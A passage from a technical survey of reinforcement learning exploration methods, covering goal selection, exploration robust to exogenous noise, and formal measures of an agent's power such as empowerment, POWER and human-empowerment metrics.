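Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for how quickly a policy must reach its target state. For a state 2 steps from the start, with a radius $L$ of 100 and an error tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.1, a policy can take up to $L(1+\epsilon) = 110$ steps on average under Lim and Auer's original standard. The second standard allows $L\epsilon$ more steps than the best policy takes, for a total of 12. The third allows an excess proportional to the distance, for a total of 2.2. In the second and third standards, the best policy is the fastest one that stays within the incremental set.

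DisCo, the algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, builds such a set without knowing it in advance. The agent keeps a list of states it can already control. It travels to each of them, tries every action there a set number of times, and records any new states it sees. It uses these data to estimate the transition probabilities and then, for each promising new state, computes an optimistic estimate of the travel time, which is the shortest average time consistent with the data. The agent adds the nearest new state to the list and repeats the process only if that state appears to be within $L$ steps, so seeing a state by chance is not enough to add it. Otherwise, the agent stops and recomputes all the policies.

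Most of the theoretical work since 2012 has reduced the number of steps this takes. Let $S$ be the number of states that are incrementally controllable within about $L$ steps, $A$ the number of actions, and $\Gamma$ the largest number of these states that a single action can lead to. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees grow as follows:

| Algorithm | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| UcbExplore (Lim and Auer) | $L^3SA/\epsilon^3$ |
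| DisCo (2020) | $L^3S\Gamma A/\epsilon^2$ |
| VALAE (2022) | $LS_{2L}A/\epsilon^2$ |
| LAE (Chen and colleagues) | $LS\Gamma A/\epsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $LSA/\epsilon^2$ |

VALAE's bound depends on $S_{2L}$, the number of states incrementally controllable within $2L$ steps, which can be exponentially larger than $S$. LAE's bound avoids this dependence, and it matches the lower bound if the environment meets an extra condition that lets the agent identify each layer of the set.

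These are growth rates, not realistic step counts. LAE's bound also includes the twelfth power of $\log S$, which is about 13 million for only 50 states, using natural logarithms. Tarbouriech and colleagues show one experiment with DisCo in their main text, on a small chain of states with $L = 4.5$. DisCo found all the target states faster than UcbExplore at each of three error tolerances, with the largest lead at the smallest tolerance.

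The most useful feature of these guarantees is that they depend little on the size of the rest of the environment. The total number of states enters DisCo's bound only through a logarithm, and LAE also works when there are infinitely many. By contrast, the number of episodes needed by the reward-free algorithm of Jin and colleagues grows with the square of the total. Tarbouriech and colleagues also point out that a policy that maximises state entropy may leave the agent unable to reach any particular state, but DisCo's recorded data even allow it to plan for new tasks among the states it controls, such as finding the route with the lowest total penalty when some actions are penalised more than others.

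*Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, by Gajane, Auer and Ortner, sets an explicit deadline for reaching a state. Its method can use any learning algorithm with low regret, meaning one that loses little compared with the best policy while it is still learning. The learner makes many trips to a candidate state, and the method counts how many exceed a step limit. With a radius of 100 and a tolerance of 0.8, the method accepts the state only if the trips average at most 130 steps and no more than about 6.5% of them take longer than 1,100. The resulting policy also gives up and resets after 1,100 steps. This deadline is too loose to guarantee quick arrival, but it catches policies that usually arrive quickly and occasionally get lost for a very long time.

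### Choosing what to practise

An agent that learns to reach many states has to decide which one to try next, and trying very easy or impossible goals wastes its time. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2021) introduces a rule for choosing goals called AdaGoal. For every goal, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of the distance to it and an estimate of how large its current policy's error could be. Among the goals that appear to lie within $L$ steps, the agent picks the one with the largest possible error, tries to reach it for a fixed number of steps, and resets. It stops when none of these goals has an estimated error above $\epsilon$.

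AdaGoal aims for all $L$-controllable states, including those the incremental set leaves out. It takes about $L^3SA/\epsilon^2$ steps, which is close to the best possible, but $S$ counts every state in the environment. This is consistent with the exponential number of steps that Lim and Auer found, because $S$ includes all 1,024 rooms in the maze of coin tosses. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that without the reset, there are environments in which every algorithm needs exponentially many steps.

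With neural networks, the agent can't compute these error estimates exactly. The neural version of AdaGoal trains several networks to estimate how easily the agent can reach each goal, and picks the goal on which they disagree most. It drops the distance limit because disagreement should be low for goals that are clearly out of reach. In *DISCOVER* (2025), an agent trying to reach one difficult target picks intermediate goals that are novel, achievable and relevant to the target. Without a target, the method scores each goal by the networks' average estimate plus $\beta$ times their disagreement, where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

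### SUN

Yang and colleagues multiply the two considerations instead of adding them. Their score for a goal $g$, seen from the agent's current state $s$, is

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}, \qquad V(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\tau}\right].$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of times the agent has visited $g$, so $1/n_g$ measures novelty. The other factor, $V$, is discounted reachability. $\tau$ is the time the agent takes to reach $g$ when it tries, and a run that never reaches $g$ contributes zero. The agent samples candidates from the states it has already visited and pursues the one with the highest score. The score is also the value of an ordinary reinforcement learning task in which reaching $g$ gives a reward of $1/n_g$.

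If no policy can reach a goal, $V$ is zero, and so is the score, however novel the goal is. But a goal with even a small chance of being reached scores above zero. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the gamble has no reset, so the agent gets one attempt. The prize then has $V = 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, and after one visit it scores 0.0099. A state that the agent can always reach in 10 steps has $V = 0.904$, but after 100 visits it scores only 0.0090, so the agent would choose the gamble.

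With resets allowed, $V$ even reverses the ranking by expected time, with 0.33 for the prize and 0.22 for the end of the 150-step corridor. Because of discounting, runs in which the gambler gets lucky early add a lot to $V$, while extra steps in an already long run lower it only slightly. The gamble has the same $V$ as a walk that is certain to arrive in about 109 steps.

A high value of $V$ does guarantee something about reliability. Runs that arrive by step $n$ contribute at most 1 each to the average, and later runs contribute at most $\gamma^{n+1}$. It follows that

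$$\Pr(\tau \le n) \ge V - \gamma^{n+1}.$$

With $V = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 229$, the agent reaches the goal within 229 steps with probability at least 0.70. Yang and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, which divides the right-hand side by $1 - \gamma^{n+1}$ and gives 0.78.

A high $V$ means that a goal is fairly close and can be reached fairly reliably, but a low $V$ is less informative because the goal could be far away, hard to reach reliably, or both. For the 150-step corridor with a deadline of 150 steps, the first bound is only 0.002, although the walk always succeeds.

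This helps with the noisy television. For an agent in front of a screen with 1,024 equally likely images, any particular image has $V = 0.09$, compared with 0.99 for a room one step away. If the agent has seen the image and the room equally often, it chooses the room. With more images, the agent is less drawn to the screen, whereas an entropy maximiser is more drawn to it. For the patch of 100 random pixels, $V$ is below $10^{-28}$. These results assume that the agent knows $V$ exactly. Yang and colleagues warn that counts are uninformative for camera images, and a neural network may not learn that it can't produce a particular pattern of static on demand.

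### Tests with isolated rooms and a trap

Because the learned $V$ is only an estimate, SUN's agent also picks a new goal if the estimate for its current goal falls below what it was when the agent chose that goal. AdaGoal and DISCOVER choose a goal at the start of each episode and keep it, although DISCOVER's agent acts randomly after reaching it.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods in small gridworlds designed so that bad choices of goal hurt performance. One has three unconnected rooms. The agent starts in each of the first two rooms in 47.5% of episodes and in the third in 5%, so it visits the third room only when it happens to start there. Another has four rooms, and the agent can enter the bottom-left one but can't leave it. Three squares near that room's entrance randomise the agent's movement half the time, so it can enter by accident.

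The table shows the entropy of visits to square-action pairs, as a fraction of its maximum, averaged over training and 20 runs.

| Gridworld | SUN | AdaGoal | DISCOVER | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three isolated rooms | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Four rooms with a trap | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.915 |

A count of distinct combinations would have missed these differences, since every method averaged more than 99% on that measure in both worlds.

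With isolated rooms, AdaGoal often sent the agent after goals in rooms it couldn't get to. The networks disagree about an unreachable goal until the agent has failed many times, and each failure uses up an episode. DISCOVER instead favoured goals close to the start, and the agent then spent most of its time acting randomly. SUN did better than both, mainly by avoiding the harm of badly chosen goals. Its lead over random actions was only 0.002, which is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

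The world with the trap gives stronger evidence for SUN. An agent that falls into the trap can't reach a goal outside it, but AdaGoal and DISCOVER make it keep trying until the episode ends. When Yang and colleagues made SUN keep each goal until the episode ended too, its score fell from 0.977 to 0.969. Changing goals therefore accounts for more than half of SUN's lead over AdaGoal. Across the two worlds, the reachability factor cut the selection of unreachable goals to about an eighth of the rate for novelty alone.

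Yang and colleagues tested the neural version of AdaGoal, which lacks the distance limit meant to exclude goals that are too far away, so AdaGoal's poor results don't contradict its theorem. They also didn't tune $\beta$, the weight that DISCOVER uses to balance near goals against novel ones.

They ran the same comparison on pendulums, mazes and simulated robots. Across 13 environments, SUN covered 86% of the space on average over training, AdaGoal 79%, DISCOVER 74% and random actions 40% (these averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs). But in a task where the agent swings a pendulum, entropy and the count of distinct states gave opposite rankings. SUN covered 83% of the states and random actions 74%, but random actions had the higher entropy, 0.947 to 0.934. To get the pendulum into an unusual position, the agent has to swing it through the common ones again and again,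 so SUN's visits were less even although it reached more states.

All these scores measure where the agent went during training, not whether it could go to a given state on request. Yang and colleagues plot how often the agents reached their self-chosen goals, but in the gridworlds the SUN agent increasingly chose goals about one step away. Success at those goals doesn't show that it could cross the map. A direct test would give each trained agent random reachable goals, each with a deadline, and record how often it reached them in time.

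## Exploration methods that discount what the agent cannot control

An agent that picks its goals by reachability avoids states it can't reliably produce, but only if it can tell one state from another. This is difficult when the agent observes through a camera, because most differences between images may have nothing to do with its actions. Several methods deal with this by changing what counts as a new state or what the agent is rewarded for.

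### Covering only what actions can affect

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with a camera walking along a path beside a pond. The agent's actions affect its position on the path, but not the ducks, ripples and light, which also change. Unlike television static, these changes are correlated over time, so a duck's current position helps predict its next one.

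They model such a world as an exogenous block Markov decision process. Each observation comes from a hidden state with two parts, the endogenous state $s$ and the exogenous state $e$, which evolve separately:

$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(e' \mid e).$$

The action appears only in the first factor, and neither part of the hidden state affects the other. As in any block Markov decision process, the observation determines the hidden state, but the agent still has to learn to separate the two parts.

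The separation can greatly reduce the exploration needed. With 50 positions on the path and ten ducks that can each be in 20 places, there are about $5 \times 10^{14}$ combined states but only 50 endogenous ones. Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent needs only one policy for each endogenous state. A policy that ignores the ducks and reaches a position as reliably as possible also reaches every combination of that position and the ducks' places as reliably as any policy could.

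This definition changes the coverage scores on the three rings of eight states. The buttons have no effect on the drifting ring or the conveyor, so the agent's position there is exogenous and the endogenous state never changes. Under random presses, the long-run entropy of the endogenous state is 3 bits on the steered ring and 0 on the other two. The definition therefore excludes coverage that comes from chance on the drifting ring and from the passage of time on the conveyor.

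### Finding the controllable part by predicting actions

One way to find the endogenous state is to train an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it. The ducks don't help with this prediction, so a compact description of the image can leave them out.

However, predicting the action from one step at a time can leave out too much. If the places on the steered ring are numbered from 0 to 7 and each is labelled with its remainder after division by 4, opposite places share a label. Pressing "right" raises the label by one (3 wraps around to 0), "left" lowers it by one (0 wraps around to 3) and "stay" leaves it unchanged. The change in label identifies every action, but the labels lose one of the 3 bits of position. An agent that spread its visits evenly over the four labels might never leave one half of the ring.

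Looking two steps ahead fixes this. To get from place 0 to place 2 in two steps, the agent must press "right" twice, and to get to place 6 it must press "left" twice. Places 2 and 6 share a label, so a model given only labels can't determine which button the agent pressed first. To predict the first action as well as possible, the model needs different labels for the two places.

The noise drops out of the longer prediction as well. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$, and let $P_k(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that it is in $s'$ after $k$ steps if it starts with $a$. For observations $x$ and $x'$ that lie $k$ steps apart, Bayes' rule gives

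$$P(a \mid x, x', k) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P_k(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,P_k(s' \mid s, b)}.$$

The probabilities of the ducks' movements and of the exact image are the same for every action, so they cancel, and the best possible prediction depends only on the two endogenous states.

This works only if the agent's policy ignores the exogenous state. For example, if the agent pressed whichever button a weather vane indicated, the vane would help predict its presses, so the learned description would include the vane.

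### Guarantees and counterexamples

Efroni and colleagues use the same principle in an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), which builds a list of action sequences. At each time step, PPE extends every sequence by every action, runs each extended sequence many times, and trains a classifier to predict from the final observation which sequence produced it. If two sequences lead to the same endogenous state, even the best classifier can't tell them apart, so PPE drops one. It finishes with one sequence for each endogenous state the agent can reach at each time step.

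With $S$ endogenous states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of episodes PPE needs grows as $S^2A^2H$, times a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of exogenous states. But every episode must begin in nearly the same endogenous state, and transitions between endogenous states must be almost deterministic. The total difference between their probabilities and those of a deterministic model can be at most $1/(4SH)$, or 0.00025 for 50 states and 20 steps.

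PPE was tested on a simulated combination lock with ten actions per step, where one wrong action rules out the full reward for the rest of the episode. Noise bits that changed slowly at random were mixed into the observations. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An agent rewarded for novelty by RND solved only the two shortest within 500,000 episodes, and a method based on one-step inverse models solved none.

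*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for resets. Its method, AC-State, trains an encoder, a neural network that gives each image one of a limited set of labels. A second model takes the labels of two images up to $K$ steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. AC-State must also penalize the amount of information in the labels, because an encoder that kept the whole image would allow equally good predictions.

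Their theorem assumes unlimited data, an endogenous state that changes deterministically, and an agent that can get from any endogenous state to any other within $D$ steps. It also assumes that the agent's policy ignores the noise and tries every action in every state. Under these assumptions, they conclude that the smallest set of labels that allows the best predictions is the endogenous state.

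In one experiment, a real robot arm moved between nine positions with a television, flashing lights and passing people in the background. AC-State recovered the nine positions from about 14,000 photographs. A one-step inverse model merged three of them, the centre and the positions to its left and right, as the theory had predicted.

In another experiment, Lamb and colleagues used the labels for exploration. The agent saw nine mazes with a walker in each but controlled only one walker. A third of its actions sent it back to the start, so the probability of taking 20 random steps without a reset was about 0.0003. The agent chose rarely seen labels as goals and planned routes to them. It covered its whole maze within 25,000 steps, while random actions reached at most a quarter of it.

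In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, however, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found a gap in the theorem. To separate two states, AC-State needs a starting state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. Opposite places on the steered ring meet this condition at two steps. Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed that $D$ steps are always enough, but Levine and colleagues give an example with four states and $D = 3$ in which two of the states need 4 steps. They prove that the number of steps needed, if finite, is at most $2D^2 + D$, and that it can grow with the square of $D$.

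The required look-ahead can also be infinite. If the steered ring had no "stay" button, the agent would alternate between odd and even places, so it could never reach two neighbouring places from the same start in the same number of steps. In periodic environments like this, AC-State can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart, however far ahead the model looks.

Levine and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the current label and action should predict the next label. On the nine mazes, AC-State and their corrected method, ACDF, both succeeded in all 20 training runs. In a version with periodic movement, AC-State succeeded in 1 run and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases, because $D$ steps are sufficient if the agent can stay put in even one endogenous state.

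### A rolled die and a timed door

Some randomness remains in the endogenous state. Suppose the agent can press a button to roll a die, which keeps its face until the next roll, like the television that changes its picture only when the agent presses a button. Whether the face changes depends on the button, so the face is part of the endogenous state. A roll has six equally likely results, so it is far from deterministic and the guarantees no longer apply. Treating the future rolls as an exogenous list fixed in advance doesn't help, because each observation would have to reveal the exogenous state, and a die shows only its current face.

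An agent that rolls at every step has 2.58 bits of entropy over the faces, all from chance. Its one-step empowerment is 0.66 bits, but it has more control when given more time and feedback, because it can roll until a six comes up, which takes six rolls on average, and then leave the die alone. It is reasonable to include the face in the endogenous state because the face persists, which lets the agent make use of a lucky roll. But an agent that rolls constantly can have the same endogenous coverage as one that selects each face in turn.

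*Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports a related failure in a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. One method rewarded prediction error only in features that help a one-step inverse model identify the agent's action. It covered 90.9% of the car's possible positions and speeds, but only 12.8% when the agent had an extra control that replaced the observation with random numbers. A likely reason is that the random numbers reveal that the agent used the extra control, which helps the model identify the action. But the experiment didn't include AC-State, and the noise didn't persist as it does with the die.

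The endogenous state can also include things that the agent can't influence. A door that opens and closes on a timetable determines where the agent can go, so it isn't exogenous. Lamb and colleagues deliberately include such obstacles because planning has to account for them. But if the agent's coverage includes the door's positions, some of that coverage comes from the passage of time rather than the agent's actions.

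### Adversarial Surprise

Adversarial Surprise, a method by Fickinger and colleagues, leaves the observations unchanged and draws the agent away from noise by making two policies compete. An exploring policy and a controlling policy take turns steering the same agent. A model that is reset each episode estimates the probability of each observation, given what the agent has seen so far. The controlling policy's reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it does well when it brings the agent somewhere familiar. The exploring policy's reward is the negative of the controlling policy's total, so it does well when it leaves the agent somewhere that stays surprising.

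In the building with a television on the sixteenth floor, the exploring policy gains nothing by taking the agent to the screen, because the controlling policy can leave for a quiet floor. If the television were in the middle of a region that the controlling policy could not leave during its turn, the exploring policy would gain by taking the agent there.

Their coverage theorem rules out this case by assumption. A state is a dark room if no state in the environment has more predictable observations. The theorem assumes that every state has a dark room exactly $T$ steps away, where $T$ is the length of the controlling policy's turn. Distance is the length of the shortest trip there or the shortest trip back, whichever is longer, and the agent must be able to make both trips with certainty. The conclusion is that every state lies within $T$ steps of some state that the agent visits.

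The theorem guarantees much less than the maximum coverage that Fickinger and colleagues describe. In a corridor of 100 quiet places with $T = 10$, each visited place accounts for itself and ten places on either side, so five visited places can be enough. In the building, one trip of the lift connects any two floors, so visiting a single quiet floor meets the guarantee when $T = 1$. The controlling policy can also remove all surprise by returning to that floor every time. The exploring policy then scores the same wherever it goes, so exploring doesn't improve its score. Good control can therefore weaken the incentive to cover the environment.

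The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. In the mazes with flashing lights, Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms during training and more rooms per episode than the other methods, again based on the best three of six runs. An agent that only minimised surprise stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall. In a shooting game based on Doom, Adversarial Surprise covered every horizontal position within the first 1,000 training steps, while RND missed both edges. These figures count the movements of both policies, so they don't show how much the controlling policy would explore alone.

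Competition between the two policies also produced some control over the noise. In one maze, the controlling policy learned to go to a dark room, the exploring policy learned to return to the flashing lights, and the controlling policy then learned to lock a door between the dark room and the lights. When Fickinger and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games without the game score, Adversarial Surprise scored highest in three. The surprise minimiser scored highest in the fourth, Freeway, where an agent avoids surprise mostly by avoiding cars.

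### Unpredictable futures

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for unpredictable futures and report that noise doesn't affect this reward, even though it seems likely to send the agent to the noisy television. Their method, C-TeC, trains a model to predict whether a state $s_f$ comes from the future of a given state and action. True examples come from later in the same run, and false ones come from the rest of the agent's stored experience. An ideal model outputs $\log p(s_f \mid s, a) - \log p(s_f)$, which is large if the state and action make that future much more likely than usual.

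The agent's reward is the negative of this output. Averaged over possible futures, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = H(S_f \mid s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s_f)\right].$$

The first term, which Mohamed and colleagues call surprise, is larger when the future is harder to predict. The second, which they call familiarity, is larger when the future consists of states that are common in the stored experience.

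The familiarity term explains why the television has no special attraction. Suppose the agent stays on the sixteenth floor, with its 1,024 images, and only the next observation counts as the future. The agent gains 10 bits of surprise because it cannot predict the image. But each image is also rare. If the floor accounts for a share $\mu$ of the stored visits, each image accounts for $\mu/1024$, so familiarity is $\log_2 \mu - 10$ bits. Surprise and familiarity therefore add up to $\log_2 \mu$, the same as for a floor with one fixed view and the same share of visits.

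The cancellation works for any noise that is drawn afresh at each moment and depends only on the place. Mohamed and colleagues similarly explain that the model learns to ignore fresh noise because it doesn't help distinguish true futures from false ones. A film on a loop is different because the current frame helps predict later frames, so the ideal reward for watching it is lower.

Randomness in the agent's destination doesn't cancel. Suppose the stored visits are spread evenly over 16 quiet floors. The agent earns $-4$ bits for the next state if it presses a button that leads to one particular floor, and 0, the highest possible reward, if it presses a button that picks a floor at random. An agent that followed this one-step reward would press the random button and give up its choice of floor.

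However, a random result isn't always better. Mohamed and colleagues built a small tree in which one branch let the agent descend at every step and the other held it in place 90% of the time. The C-TeC agent chose the fast branch. Most of its stored visits were to the end of that branch, so the future states there were more familiar.

The noisy-television test used a 256-by-256 grid with a region of randomly changing colours, and the agent covered every state. The only comparison was with the maximum possible coverage, so the test doesn't show whether other methods would have struggled in the same grid.

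C-TeC also visited more distinct states than RND and two other exploration methods when controlling a simulated ant, humanoid and robot arm. The humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over a wall. The formula above can't fully explain these results. C-TeC measures the distance between separate representations of the present and the future, and when Mohamed and colleagues replaced this distance with a single network that could learn the same quantity, the agent explored poorly.

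### Learning progress

To keep a curious agent away from static, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes rewarding the reduction in prediction error instead of the error itself. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a model to predict the next observation and updates it at regular intervals. The reward is

$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \varepsilon_{\text{old}}\right] - \log \varepsilon_{\text{new}},$$

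where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared prediction error before and after the latest update. If an update cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, the reward is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Static leaves the error where it was, so its average reward is about zero.

A second network estimates the old model's average error, which makes the comparison less noisy than using the old model's error on one observation. Under simplifying assumptions, including independent Gaussian noise, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The first result is only a lower bound, so a larger reward doesn't always mean that the agent has learned more.

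The main test of coverage used a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states. Averaged over ten runs, LPM visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. It had the highest coverage under both kinds of noise. Without noise, it visited about 1,269 states, compared with 1,276 for a method that rewards distance in time from earlier states.

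In the simulated car, LPM's coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0% when the noisy control was available, but four of the other six methods covered more than LPM without noise. The best of these rewarded disagreement among several models, and its coverage fell from 91.2% to 61.0% with noise. LPM's lead under noise is uncertain because its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

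*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also tested LPM on three Atari games, each with and without noise triggered by idle actions. LPM scored highest in four of the six cases, and noise lowered its scores by at most 4.7%. The agents received the game score as a reward too, so these results concern learning a task with LPM's help and don't test exploration without a reward.

LPM gives the agent no lasting reward for watching static, but it does reward the agent for learning about things it can't control. The agent earns reward for watching a looping film until it can predict the film. It also earns reward on the drifting ring while it learns that the buttons do nothing there. Once it has learned all it can about the drifting ring and the steered ring, it earns nothing on either, even though its buttons control the steered ring.

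### What the corrected coverage measures

The methods remove different things, and each leaves a way for the agent to earn credit without control:

| Method | What it discounts | What can still earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the endogenous state | Changes that neither respond to the agent nor affect it | Dice the agent rolls and doors it can't move |
| Adversarial Surprise | Noise that the controlling policy can escape | Noise that it can't escape in time |
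| C-TeC | Fresh noise in what the agent sees | Random destinations |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Anything the agent can't learn or has already learned | Predictable events that the agent can't influence |

Coverage of the endogenous state comes closest to measuring control. If the endogenous state changes deterministically and the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within $D$ steps, the agent can reach every counted state on demand. On the three rings, the maximum coverage is 3, 0 and 0 bits, the same as four-step empowerment. When past visits are evenly spread, C-TeC's ideal one-step reward is instead highest on the drifting ring, where the agent has no control. It is $-1.42$ bits there and $-3$ bits on both the steered ring and the conveyor.

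An agent that presses buttons at random on the steered ring still gets the full 3 bits, so even endogenous coverage doesn't show whether the agent has learned any routes. The studies of inverse models test control more directly because they use the learned states for planning. In the maze comparison, Levine and colleagues counted a training run as a success only if its labels were good enough to plan a fixed list of actions.

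## Coverage as a measure of power

A powerful agent can bring about many different outcomes, so visiting a wide range of states looks like a sign of power. Its reliability as a sign depends mostly on how random the environment is and whether the agent uses its options.

### When coverage matches empowerment

Fix a starting state $s$ and a horizon of $n$ steps. Let $A$ be the agent's sequence of $n$ actions and $S_n$ the state it ends in. However the agent chooses its actions, the mutual information $I(A;S_n)$ can't exceed the entropy $H(S_n)$. Empowerment therefore can't exceed the greatest final-state entropy that the agent could achieve over the same horizon:

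$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) \le \max_{p(a)} H(S_n).$$

In a deterministic world, state entropy and empowerment are equal if the agent observes the full state. If two states look the same to the agent, they count as two outcomes in state entropy but only one in empowerment.

When there is little noise, the greatest entropy is close to empowerment. If no sequence of actions leaves more than $h$ bits of uncertainty about the final state, the greatest entropy exceeds empowerment by at most $h$ bits. Suppose an agent has ten buttons, each assigned its own cell. Pressing a button takes the agent to that cell 95% of the time and to one of the ten cells at random otherwise. The greatest entropy is 3.32 bits and each button leaves 0.41 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 2.91 bits.

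An observer usually has only a record of what the agent did, which is weaker evidence. In a deterministic, fully observed world where every run starts in the same state, the entropy of the agent's positions at step $n$ is a lower bound on its $n$-step empowerment. On the open floor of the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that picks two moves at random has a final-state entropy of 3.54 bits, just below its empowerment of 3.70 bits. The bound can fail if runs start in different states. An agent that starts each run in one of eight cells at random and can never leave that cell has a final-state entropy of 3 bits but zero empowerment.

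The record gives no upper bound, because an agent that stays put among many options scores zero however much it could do.

Pooling visits over time breaks the relation, because pooled state entropy can be higher or lower than empowerment. The conveyor is deterministic and has 3 bits of long-run state entropy but no empowerment, since all its coverage comes from the passage of time. In the hall with 16 rooms, one-step empowerment is 4.09 bits. But if visits are pooled from before and after that step, at least half of them are to the hall, so the pooled entropy can't exceed 3 bits.

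### POWER

Empowerment counts outcomes without asking what anyone might want from them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they represent each goal by a reward function $R$. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the optimal value of state $s$, which is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can earn from there. For reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

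$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front makes the weights of all later steps add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent could get by pursuing each reward function optimally, with later steps counting for less.

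In the simplest case, each state has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a state it can never leave has a POWER of 0.5, the average reward. If it can move directly to any of $n$ states and stay there, it picks the best of $n$ random rewards, which averages $n/(n+1)$. That is 0.67 for two states and 0.91 for ten.

The three eight-state rings all have 3 bits of long-run state entropy, but POWER distinguishes the steered ring from the other two. On the steered ring, the agent can walk to the best state and stay there, so POWER approaches 8/9, or about 0.89, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On the drifting ring and the conveyor, every policy earns the same reward, so POWER is 0.5.

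*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) compares POWER with empowerment and raises two objections to empowerment. One is that it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's discount. Turner gives an example of a state whose $n$-step empowerment depends on whether $n$ is even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The same happens in the hall with 16 rooms if the agent has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps the agent can be in any of the rooms, so empowerment is 4 bits, but after an even number it is always back in the hall, so empowerment is zero. POWER does have a limit here, 0.72, because a patient agent spends half its time in the best room and half in the hall.

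The other objection is that two states can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over its path. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms on the ground floor and then climbs to one of two rooms upstairs, where it stays. In the first building, each ground-floor room has stairs to a different upstairs room. In the second, each ground-floor room has stairs to both upstairs rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings, since the agent can always reach exactly two rooms. But the agent can choose the best room on each floor independently only in the second building. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

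Turner grants that a different version of empowerment could handle such cases, perhaps one that measures the channel from actions to whole trajectories. Counting paths separates the two buildings, giving 1 bit for one and 2 bits for the other. The objection about horizons is also weaker because POWER needs a discount, which sets a time scale too. But a discount spreads its weight over all later steps, so the result can't flip between odd and even horizons.

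Measuring POWER also requires choosing a distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER. Their theorems therefore compare states under every permutation of a distribution, which is every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one state offers a copy of all the useful options of another, at least as many permutations give it more POWER than the other state as give it less.

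### Counting the goals an agent can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take a different route from goals to power. They want a measure of the power that people have around an AI system, so that the system can preserve it. They treat a goal $g$ as a set of states, such as all the states in which a door is open. For each goal, let $C_g$ be its attainment probability, the probability that the person reaches it if they pursue it. (In general they also discount $C_g$ for delay, but none of the examples here need that.) The person's power is

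$$I_\zeta = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ controls how much a goal counts if the person can attain it only some of the time.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. One is that adding a goal the person can't reach must not change their power. Another is that the power from two independent games must add up, which is why the formula uses a logarithm. The most important axiom for comparing control with coverage is a preference for reliability, under which moving some attainment probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. This requires $\zeta > 1$, and they suggest $\zeta = 2$.

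*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which has four possible outcomes, each with an attainment probability of one half. The sum of the attainment probabilities, each raised to the power $\zeta$, is 2 for the certain outcomes and $4 \times (1/2)^\zeta$ for the coin tosses, which is less than 2 whenever $\zeta$ exceeds 1. With $\zeta = 2$, the person has 1 bit of power in the first case and 0 bits in the second. The greatest final-state entropy gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the certain outcomes and 2 for the coin tosses. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases because the person controls one binary choice.

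For a single action, with each outcome as a goal and a person who always picks the best action, Heitzig and Potham prove that

$$I_\zeta \ge \max_{p(a)} \left[ I(A;S') - (\zeta-1)\,H(S' \mid A) \right].$$

The right-hand side is empowerment when $\zeta = 1$. When $\zeta = 2$, it is empowerment minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so it can be negative.

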